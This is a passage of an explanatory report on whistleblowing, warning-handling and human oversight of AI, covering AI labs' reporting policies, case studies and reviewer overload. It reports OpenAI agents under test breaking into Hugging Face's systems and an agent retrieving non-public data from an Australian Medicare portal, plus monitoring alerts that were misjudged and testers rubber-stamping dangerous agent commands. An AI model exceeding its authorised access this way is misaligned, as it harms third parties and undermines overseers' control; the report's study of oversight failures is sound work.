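| EU directive with the AI Act | Few, though small employers may have no internal channel | Harms that breach no EU law the directive covers |
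| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Possibly staff of companies that only use AI | Harms that break no federal law and pose no specific danger to public safety, public health or national security |

The federal bill will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress begins in January 2027, and Grassley or someone else would then have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both houses of the new Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

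Another federal proposal could affect SB 53. The Great American AI Act, a draft that two House members released in June 2026, would have created whistleblower protections and overridden state rules on AI development for three years, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. The members then split it into 11 bills, none of which had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One member's office said the package would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. If the package passes, Californian employees will need to check whether they still have an anonymous reporting channel and monthly updates on their reports.

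### Reporting policies at AI laboratories

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first leading AI developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. It expanded the policy from three pages to 13 in January 2026. Anthropic has since published a policy on suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI stresses that this is not a complete whistleblowing policy, because Anthropic handles other violations under policies it had not made public.

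| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the published policy covers | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Who may use it | Employees, interns, contractors and others working for the company | Employees and directors, and apparently research partners |
| Anonymous channel | Integrity Line, which the compliance team manages | NAVEX, an outside reporting tool |
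| Who receives a safety report | Compliance team, which consults subject experts | Responsible Scaling Officer, or an executive who does not answer to that officer |

Anthropic also has an emergency system for harmful uses of its services and a general forum for safety suggestions, according to a company document on its voluntary commitments (Anthropic). Employees can use the forum to raise concerns that don't involve a broken rule, while the anonymous channel is specifically for potential violations of the company's commitments.

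OpenAI's policy is broader, but it treats misconduct and AI safety concerns very differently. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and provide an update within 30 days. Investigators gather documents and interview people. For AI safety concerns, the policy sets no deadlines and states that the review is not a formal investigation. The review is meant to establish whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. If they are, the compliance team may conclude that the matter is a business or policy decision and not pursue it further.

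Suppose an OpenAI employee discovers that a team skipped a test required by the Preparedness Framework. The policy lists noncompliance with the framework as an AI safety concern, but an intentional violation of AI safety policy as misconduct. Whether her report leads to an investigation and a 30-day update could therefore depend on the team's intentions, which she may not be able to know. OpenAI has a reasonable argument for handling safety concerns separately, since experts can disagree about a model's risks without anyone having done wrong, but it could still give both kinds of concern the same deadlines.

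AIWI judged that OpenAI's 2026 policy fully or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. It also found that the policy did not commit the company to SB 53's monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, or annual notice to employees of their rights. OpenAI may do these things without writing them in the policy. AIWI had discussed its criticisms with OpenAI beforehand, and the company said that a revision was already under way.

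Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by late January 2026, according to AIWI. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), a survey of AI companies, xAI said it had a policy but kept it private, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. Job applicants and outside experts cannot check a private policy, though it may be a good one. AIWI points out that no major AI company publishes figures on how well its whistleblowing system works, whereas 54% of companies in a Dutch study published statistics on their whistleblowing cases.

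The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. When AIWI ran a campaign asking companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, one company, which the article does not name, sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

### Employees' collective action in 2026

Employees of AI laboratories have also raised concerns together, outside any official channel. In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it or lose equity they had already earned (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. A few weeks later, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter calling for a "right to warn" the public about serious AI risks. They argued that ordinary whistleblower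 protections were not enough because these focus on illegal activity, and many AI risks are not yet regulated.

More employees spoke up in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI. One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying," according to a New York Times article republished by The Irish Times. A dozen employees told The New York Times that colleagues at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google were organising through office messaging, encrypted chats and private dinners. Some urged top executives to pause development until better safeguards were in place. Safety researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI and an employee of Google DeepMind spoke out under their own names.

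In the same week, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. The coalition aims to create stronger safeguards and help workers collectively hold a company to its safety commitments. Mishkin asked people thinking of resigning to consider how they could use their leverage by staying.

Acting together can weaken each reason for silence. Managers will find 50 people harder to ignore, or to dismiss as troublemakers, than one. An employee who doubts her own judgement can learn that her colleagues have reached the same conclusion. The group chat suggests that many people at Anthropic already agreed in private.

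A group can also discourage dissent, since a researcher who thinks a pause would be a mistake may not want to say so in a chat full of people demanding one. The public statements cannot show what most employees think. Mint, summarising an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes researchers and executives at Anthropic and OpenAI as divided over whether to continue developing the most advanced models.

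Legal protection for this kind of action is uncertain. American labour law protects most employees below the level of supervisor when they act together over their working conditions, but a demand to slow down AI for the sake of the public might not count as a demand about working conditions. The Irish Times reported that companies also feared breaching competition law if they agreed among themselves to pause.

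AI researchers also have bargaining power that most workers lack, because their employers compete to hire them. The lender could replace its ten loan officers within a few months. But if all ten signed one letter, and each included two or three declined applications that looked odd, they would have evidence of a pattern that no single officer could show alone.

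## What organisations do with a warning once it is raised

A letter from all ten loan officers would have to go through the same stages as the analysts' letter, which has now waited 45 days. Someone has to receive it and know they are responsible for it, assess whether it is right, decide what to do, reply to the senders, and check later whether the decision worked. The executive has received the analysts' letter, but the analysts cannot tell whether she is looking into it, has rejected it or has forgotten it.

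In the four cases below, warnings went wrong at different stages. Three of the cases involve OpenAI, partly because journalists, politicians and lawyers examined the company closely in 2026. These cases do not show that OpenAI handles warnings worse than its rivals.

### Two employees' emails at OpenAI

In September 2026, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The employees worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the full article, republished by DT Next, executives told them the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures.

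The executives did answer the warning that the monitoring might not be good enough, so "ignored" is not quite the right word. But their answer was about the release date. A company can reasonably accept some risk to meet a deadline, but it has to estimate the risk first, and the article does not mention anyone doing so.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company was committed to safety, took concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. He also said it recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some AI development. The article does not quote him denying the exchange. It relies on messages the newspaper saw and on unnamed employees. The newspaper is also suing OpenAI over copyright. The exchange probably took place, but outsiders can't judge how specific the emails were.

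More monitoring also might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI's engineers saw the unauthorised traffic in May and did not understand its significance until July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, which staff traced to agents under test. The staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI later admitted in its technical report that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

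The tool worked in June, and the people who read its alert misjudged it. Better monitoring might have produced more alerts, but somebody would still have had to connect the June alert with what a different team had seen in May. Axios does not mention whether the staff on call knew about the May sighting, though their decision is easier to understand if they didn't.

People outside OpenAI also had trouble getting the company's attention. In September, researchers at the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy non-profit, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private chats on a compromised device. They used OpenAI's official programme for such reports, but little happened until one of them, Patrick Wardle, contacted friends at the company and its chief information security officer. These contacts were responsive, and OpenAI fixed the flaw. A loan applicant who spots a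 mistake in a lender's tool is unlikely to know anyone in the lender's risk team.

### The Tumbler Ridge conversations

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user who had described gun violence scenarios over several days. About a dozen employees discussed the conversations. Some saw signs of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Others doubted that the case met the standard for involving the police, according to Financial Express's *The chatbot killer*.

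OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. A spokeswoman later said that a report would have required "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". In February 2026, the 18-year-old user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in an attack that began at the family home and ended at a school.

Accounts differ on who at OpenAI decided not to alert the police. The Decoder and Financial Express attribute the decision to management. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) goes further and describes leaders overruling their staff. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, wrote that the group of a dozen employees debated the question and decided against a report themselves. All four draw on Wall Street Journal reporting, so the agreement among the first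 three is weak evidence that management decided.

Lawsuits have since given another account, in which OpenAI's global affairs team, under the political strategist Chris Lehane, blocked recommendations to alert the police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies this.

Knowing who made the decision would help explain what went wrong. If the dozen employees decided among themselves, the people who knew the conversations best weighed the evidence and disagreed. If senior managers decided, the warning reached people with the authority to act, and they rejected it. If the global affairs team blocked it, people responsible for the company's public image decided a question about public safety. More than a year later, there is still no agreed public account of who was responsible for the decision.

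OpenAI's threshold may have been a bigger problem than how the company applied it. The attack came eight months after the conversations, so a reviewer could have correctly judged in June that nothing was imminent. An employee who thought the rule was wrong needed a way to challenge it, as well as a way to dispute a decision about one user.

After the ban, the user opened a second account, which OpenAI did not detect until after the police had released a name.

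In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The company also told Canadian ministers that it had lowered its threshold for referring users to the police. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will consider a referral. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with assessments, and the company has a direct contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. OpenAI says it would refer the same conversations today. The Next Web points out that these changes are voluntary and that Canadian law does not require such reports.

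British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and Altman in September 2026. According to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), all of their claims are untested, and the case centres on a duty to warn that no court has ever applied to an AI company.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Services Australia, the government agency that runs Medicare, did not notice the access.

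OpenAI had to pass this warning to the agency, which then had to pass it to the rest of the government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructed the events from emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament, with dates in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | |
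| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 1 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 4 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office hears about it | 4 |

The first 54 days are the easiest to excuse, because OpenAI found the incident during a review of billions of past agent runs and apparently had nothing to report for most of that time. The next 29 days are harder to defend. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. That is a sensible aim for a final report but a poor reason to delay a first notice, because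 the portal stayed open to anyone else who found the same weakness.

OpenAI then sent its email at 2.42 am to an address where the public can report security problems, and nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours. The agency handled the warning much faster than OpenAI did. Its security staff tested the claim before escalating it, rated the impact as low, and took the portal offline on the day they confirmed the weakness.

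The agency was slower to pass the news on. On 19 September, someone from the responsible minister's office asked Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, whether he had involved the country's AI Safety Institute. He had not, because his team had concentrated on verifying and fixing the problem. The minister's office suggested sending the institute some advice, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The minister's staff expected questions from what Bovens calls a forum, and that expectation seems to have helped get the information passed on.

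Kwon apologised at the inquiry. OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported. Kwon said the company had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. The government is considering making such reports mandatory, which OpenAI says it would welcome. Without that requirement, a company that keeps quiet about a similar breach may well get less criticism than OpenAI did for reporting its own late.

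### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, ran from 2015 to 2019. It used record matching and simple arithmetic, not modern AI. The Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year. If the result did not match what the person had reported, and they could not explain the difference, the department could claim that they owed it money.

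Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits in the other half, when she earned nothing. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over the whole year, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight she claimed. The department then asks her to repay benefits she was entitled to. Like the lender's income defect, this error mostly affects people whose work does not fit the pattern the system was designed for.

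Staff and others repeatedly warned about Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which could compel evidence, traced what happened to the warnings in its *Report* (2023). In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that income averaging did not fit the law. A briefing to the minister, Scott Morrison, in early 2015 indicated that the plan would need new legislation, but the proposal that went to cabinet soon afterwards said it would not. The commission found that Morrison had allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask how the advice had changed. He rejected the finding.

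Front-line staff objected once the scheme was running. In early 2017, Colleen Taylor, an experienced compliance officer, emailed the head of the Department of Human Services, Kathryn Campbell. Taylor warned that the system was claiming money people did not owe and that staff no longer did the checks that would have shown this. Her concerns reached several senior officials, but the averaging continued. The commission concluded that Campbell did nothing of substance when she received information showing that the scheme was illegal.

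Warnings also came from outside the department. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department accepted those rulings for the individuals concerned but did not change the scheme. It also did not appeal, though an appeal might have led to a court ruling that covered everyone. In August 2018, an outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful in these cases. That department never asked for a final version.

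The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its most senior legal adviser concluded that the practice was unlawful. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, according to a 2021 Federal Court ruling, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)*. In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had together breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times.

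Robodebt has by far the best evidence of the four cases, because the commission questioned the senior officials under oath and read their emails. The accounts of the two OpenAI employees and of Tumbler Ridge rest largely on unnamed sources and untested claims.

### Sorting the failures

A warning can fail because nobody recognises what it means, nobody passes it on, someone with authority rejects it, or someone acts on it too late. "They ignored the warning" could describe any of these cases, so it does not help an organisation decide what to change.

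| Failure | Example | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Not recognised | OpenAI staff saw unauthorised traffic in May and an alert in June without seeing the wider danger | One person who reviews related alerts together |
| Not passed on | Cabinet did not hear that Robodebt needed new legislation | The lawyers' original advice, attached to the proposal |
| Heard and rejected | OpenAI executives told two employees that testing had to move quickly | Written reasons and someone to appeal to |
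| Acted on late | OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about the portal | A deadline for a short first notice |

The wrong remedy may achieve very little. A hotline to the chief executive would not have helped the engineers who saw the traffic in May, because they did not know they had anything to report. Training Robodebt's front-line staff to recognise errors would not have helped either, because Taylor had already recognised them and told the head of her department.

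Warnings can also fail in more than one way. The early legal advice on Robodebt did not reach cabinet, later warnings reached senior officials who did not act on them, and the government stopped the scheme years too late. Fixing the first problem alone might have prevented the scheme, because cabinet might not have approved it. Directors face a similar risk if the summaries they receive leave out red flags.

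Tumbler Ridge is harder to classify. Managers appear to have heard a warning and rejected it, but if Quiroz-Gutierrez's account is right, the employees did not recognise the danger clearly enough to agree on a report. Rejecting a warning is also not always a failure, because some warnings are wrong.

### How many warnings prove unfounded

These four cases were chosen because something bad happened. When a test went smoothly, journalists had little reason to look for an earlier email from an employee worried about monitoring. To judge the executives fairly, an outsider would need to know how many similar emails they received and how many proved unfounded. None of the published accounts gives either number.

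Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes a meeting in the summer of 2025 at which OpenAI staff reviewed about ten cases to work out when to refer a case to the police. The company was then referring about 15 to 30 cases a year. Its investigators wanted to refer far more, but its lawyers argued for users' privacy, and the company pointed to the distress that an unannounced police visit can cause a young person and their family.

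In one case, a teenager in Texas role-played shooting his teachers and classmates, and uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI staff warned about him, but the company's leaders decided not to report him. As far as employees know, he has not committed any violence. These staff seem to have had at least as much reason for concern as those who warned about the Tumbler Ridge user, but only the Tumbler Ridge user is known to have attacked anyone.

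Even good reviewers will mostly raise false alarms when real attackers are rare. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 violent conversations a year, each with a different user, and five of those users will go on to attack someone. If the reviewers suspect four of the five and only 3% of the rest, they would report about 304 people, of whom only four, or one in 76, would be real attackers.

That does not settle whether they should make the reports. Many people would accept 75 needless police visits for every attack prevented, but a report may not prevent an attack even when the danger is real. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Diab points out that police and mental health professionals already knew a lot about the Tumbler Ridge user, while OpenAI had only the conversations. Police had visited the home several times and had at one point temporarily removed guns from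 it. Diab also warns that compulsory reporting could overwhelm the police with cases based on fiction or passing anger.

OpenAI has since become much more willing to report. It made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). At that rate, it would make over 800 in a year, at least 26 times as many as the 15 to 30 that Mint describes. Some of the increase may come from user growth, and the two figures may not count the same things. Rijo notes that OpenAI published no baseline. The total also doesn't measure how often the police found a real danger. Even that figure would be imperfect, because a planned attack that the police prevent can look much like a false alarm.

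Hindsight is less of a problem when someone could have easily checked the warning at the time. The Australian government could have asked its own senior lawyers in any year of the scheme whether averaging was lawful. The department did not need to know how many earlier complaints had been unfounded in order to ask. By contrast, nobody could have tested in June 2025 whether a particular teenager would kill people the following February.

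The analysts' letter is also quick to check. The lender could take 20 old applications from people with several jobs and compare the payslips with the tool's recommendations, which would take less than three and a half hours at ten minutes each. If the tool's error rate for these people were 2%, the same as for everyone else, the chance of finding three or more mistakes would be below 1%. With the income defect, the check should find about ten. Even if only one such letter in 20 proved right, each defect found would take under 70 hours of checking. The executive therefore cannot excuse her silence by arguing that most warnings prove wrong.

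A log of past warnings would help with less obvious cases. For each warning, the lender could record what it checked, what it found and whether the problem appeared later. If only two of last year's 60 warnings were right, the lender might look for a quicker way to check new ones, but it should not conclude that the next one is wrong.

### What a sound response needs

The executive could have avoided most of the trouble with the analysts' letter if the lender had required a named owner, a deadline, written reasons and a way to appeal for every serious warning.

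Each warning needs one owner who can act on it, preferably someone who gains nothing by rejecting it. At the lender, that is the head of risk, who can halt the tool and whose pay does not depend on the number of loans. Naming the owner before a warning arrives also prevents the kind of uncertainty that arose over who decided not to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge user.

The owner's deadline for answering a warning should depend on how quickly harm builds up. A warning about a possible shooting may need a decision within hours. The income defect makes the lender wrongly decline 20 people every working day, so it has wrongly declined about 640 during 45 calendar days without an answer. A limit of five working days would have kept that to 100, if the lender had then stopped using the tool for applicants with several jobs. The organisation should also decide in advance what happens if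 the owner misses the deadline. The lender could rule that if the head of risk hasn't answered by the fifth day, officers will assess those applicants by hand until he does.

Written reasons have to address what the warning claimed. If the concern is about monitoring, "We need to release on time" is not an adequate reply. An adequate one would be "We will run these two tests with the current monitoring because the models cannot reach the internet, and we will review this on Friday", even if it later turned out to be mistaken. It states a fact that can be checked, so an employee who knows that the models can reach the internet can reply immediately.

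Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that, before acting on a decision, organisations record who challenged it and whether the decision owner accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge. The public version would omit challengers' names so that junior staff could object without being penalised, which would supplement other protections for people who report problems. They also warn about companies that log an objection only after the decision, when it can no longer change anything, and so create a record that somebody listened.

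Writing all this down takes time, and some warnings do not deserve much of it. The lender could answer an officer's doubt about a single score in one line and keep the full procedure for warnings about a whole group of applicants or a serious harm. A written reply also creates evidence that lawyers can use against the company. That may discourage managers from writing frankly, but an unanswered letter is little better for the company's defence.

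An appeal should go to someone who did not make the original decision. If the head of risk rejected their letter, the analysts could take it to internal audit. OpenAI's published policy has no such route for safety concerns. To keep every lost argument from becoming an appeal, a company can limit appeals to cases where the owner missed the deadline, did not address the evidence or accepted a risk of serious harm.

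A right of appeal can leave the underlying problem in place, as it did under Robodebt. Some people appealed and won, but the department treated each ruling as a decision about one person's debt. If the lender's auditors uphold the analysts' appeal, the result should therefore apply to every applicant with several jobs, including those the lender has already declined.

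## How to keep oversight from piling up at senior levels

Deadlines, written reasons and appeals all take senior people's time. Suppose the lender's tool now flags 200 of each day's 2,000 outputs for closer review. Forty concern people with several jobs and take ten minutes each. The other 160, such as large loans, take five minutes each. That averages six minutes a case, or 20 hours of review a day. The lender gives all of it to one senior reviewer, who has five hours a day for the work. She gets through 50 cases a day and leaves 150, so after five days 750 people are waiting.

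If the loan officers settle 180 of the flagged cases and pass only 20 to the senior reviewer, she needs just two hours. But the officers need 18 hours between them, or 1 hour 48 minutes each. Each officer also has 180 ordinary applications to get through, and the time for each one falls from 2 minutes 40 seconds to just over two minutes. Delegation moves the work without reducing it, so unless the lender allows for those 18 hours, the rubber-stamping will move from the senior reviewer to the officers.

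### Why delay rises sharply near capacity

Long delays can also build up when a reviewer has enough time on paper. The basic formula for a queue is

average time in the system = 1 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate)

where the time in the system includes both the wait and the review itself. At six minutes a case, the senior reviewer's service rate is ten cases an hour.

| Cases arriving per hour | Share of her time in use | Average time in the system |
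|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 10 minutes |
| 8 | 80% | 30 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours |

Going from 8 to 9.5 arrivals an hour adds 19% more cases but makes the average delay four times as long, because cases arrive unevenly and she cannot save idle time for later. Suppose five extra cases arrive at once. At 8 arrivals an hour, she has time for two more cases each hour, so she clears the extra cases in about two and a half hours. At 9.5, she has time for only half a case more each hour, so clearing them takes about ten hours.

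The formula assumes a single reviewer, cases that arrive at random at a steady average rate, and many short reviews with a few very long ones. It gives a long-run average, counts only working hours, and applies only while cases arrive more slowly than she can review them. When they arrive faster, as with the 200 flagged cases, the queue keeps growing. If every case took exactly six minutes, the wait before review would halve, but a rush of applications every Monday morning would lengthen it.

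The least realistic assumption is that she works at the same speed however long the queue is. She could clear all 200 cases in her five hours by spending 90 seconds on each. The backlog would disappear, and the lender's reports would show that a senior person had approved every flagged case.

Each level of approval can add a queue, so having fewer levels can make decisions faster. Patacconi (2009), in *Coordination and delay in hierarchies*, modelled organisations that need to act quickly without duplicating work. When specialisation brings large benefits, the model's hierarchies tend to flatten as urgency increases.

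### Who makes the decision when the senior person is overloaded

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior who knows enough about a case chooses what she thinks best. If she does not know enough, she accepts her subordinate's proposal, because her own guess would probably be worse. He then has real authority, although she keeps formal authority. The paper gives overload as one cause, since a superior with too many decisions to make cannot learn about each one and ends up endorsing many proposals she would have rejected had she known more.

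In their model, leaving aside the cost of her effort, the superior can expect to gain

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

where E is the chance that she learns enough to judge the case herself, e is the chance that her subordinate does, and B is what the best decision is worth to her. His favourite decision is worth only a fraction α of that to her, because they want somewhat different things.

Suppose B is 100 and α is 0.8. If the senior reviewer has time to investigate 90% of cases and the officers investigate half, she can expect 94. If she has time for only a quarter (50 of 200), she can expect 55. Persuading the officers to investigate 90% would then raise this to 79, but the same increase would add only about three points if she could investigate 90% herself. An overloaded lender should therefore worry more about how well its officers check cases than about how many people above them sign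 off.

Delegation can also make officers check more. If the senior reviewer investigates nine cases in ten herself, an officer's findings decide only one in ten, so he has little reason to look closely. Giving him the formal right to decide removes the risk that she will overrule him. Aghion and Tirole argue that, in a sense, the best organisations always run with some overload, because it stops superiors from interfering. The drawback of delegation is a loss of control, which is greater the more the officer's aims differ from the senior reviewer's.

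In the model, a subordinate who has learned nothing recommends doing nothing. But a loan officer with an AI tool can learn nothing and still pass on the tool's recommendation. If the senior reviewer accepts it without checking, two people have approved the decision, but the tool has effectively determined it.

Which cases to delegate depends on who knows how to solve them. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, proposes a hierarchy to deal with the cost of matching a problem with someone who can solve it. Front-line workers learn to handle the most common or easiest problems, and specialists deal with the harder or more exceptional ones. At the lender, every officer could learn to add up two sets of payslips, because that problem comes up 40 times a day, but few need to know how to value income from a trust fund.

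By this reasoning, the lender can relieve its senior reviewer either by hiring a second reviewer or by teaching the officers to solve one more common problem. But the arrangement works only if officers can tell when a problem is beyond them. The woman's application looks like an easy case of low income, so an officer would probably decide it himself and get it wrong.

These are economic theories about organisations in general. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) reviewed the early empirical work and reported that it had so far confirmed many of the main predictions, though both authors had helped develop the theory. There is less evidence about AI at work. *From Automation to Augmentation* (Espinal Maya, 2026) reviewed 120 papers on designing workplaces around people and AI, and only 14 had direct evidence on who has the authority to make decisions.

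### Evidence that overloaded reviewers rubber-stamp

Many organisations do not try to approve everything in advance. ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, polled more than 3,400 people in such jobs. Of these, 36% said humans at their organisation approved most AI actions beforehand, 26% said humans reviewed selected decisions or patterns afterwards, and 11% said humans stepped in only when alerted. Another 20% did not know how humans oversaw AI decisions.

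The poll does not measure rubber-stamping, since a respondent can know that someone approves each action without knowing whether that person reads what they approve. It is worrying that 20% did not know, because these are the professionals an organisation would ask. But some of them may have little to do with AI systems. ISACA also sells AI training and qualifications, so it benefits when organisations look unprepared.

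Code review shows more directly what happens when the work outgrows the reviewers. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double engineers' productivity within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

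By the end, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share reviewed by at least one human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%.

People still did more reviewing in total. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 there were 310 in April 2026, and humans reviewed about 211 of those, up from 89. But the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month, and approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

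A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing to add. Still, if reviewers had examined the extra work as closely as before, they would probably have found more to comment on. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so either much of the earlier review was unnecessary or the damage takes longer to appear. He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality but could not rule out slower problems, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on its engineers' use of the tools, so other companies may see a smaller shift.

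*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author had formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for much of it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI cannot fully explain why it is low.

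The clearest evidence of rubber-stamping comes from coding agents' permission requests. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Neither figure proves rubber-stamping by itself, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% were safe.

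To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier requests.

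The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also published the result while replacing most of these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the testers' stakes were the same throughout a session, so low stakes do not easily explain why they got so much worse. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off, so some users avoid these decisions altogether.

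Users approve nearly every command Claude Code proposes, but they reject 39% of its plans for whole tasks. They may often reject a plan because they want something else built, not because they have spotted a danger. Even so, they evidently read some of what the agent shows them.

### Ways to reduce the load

The lender can start by sorting its decisions into risk tiers. For each kind of decision, it asks how much harm an error could do, whether the error could be corrected, and how often the tool is wrong, then uses the answers to set the level of review.

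| Risk tier | Applications a day | Review before the letter goes out | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,800 | An officer's usual quick look | 62 |
| Middle | 180 | An officer checks the documents | 18 |
| High | 20 | The senior reviewer decides | 2 |

Claude Code's auto mode uses a similar arrangement. The agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the user's project without one, because the user can see and undo those changes. Most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go through an automated check.

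Tiers fail when a serious error looks harmless. Before anyone knew about the income defect, the lender would probably have put the woman's small loan in the low tier. The high tier can also grow too large. After each embarrassing mistake, a manager will want to move another kind of case into it, and nobody gets much credit for moving one back down. If 60 cases a day end up there, the senior reviewer needs six hours to review them and is over capacity again.

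A delegated limit sets how much a person can decide without asking. An officer might decide on loans of up to £5,000 and the team manager on loans of up to £25,000, with only larger ones going to the senior reviewer. The lender writes the limits down, trains people to use them and records who used them. But a limit based on the size of the loan reflects what the lender could lose more than what the applicant could lose. Someone refused a £1,000 loan for a car repair could lose her job. Limits also give people a reason to split a £9,000 loan into two smaller ones. If the senior reviewer regularly reverses decisions within an officer's limit, the officer will stop investigating those applications, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts.

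With escalation by exception, staff or software handle normal cases and refer only unusual ones upward. Experienced users of Claude Code seem to move towards this on their own, approving fewer individual actions but still stepping in when something looks wrong. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%.

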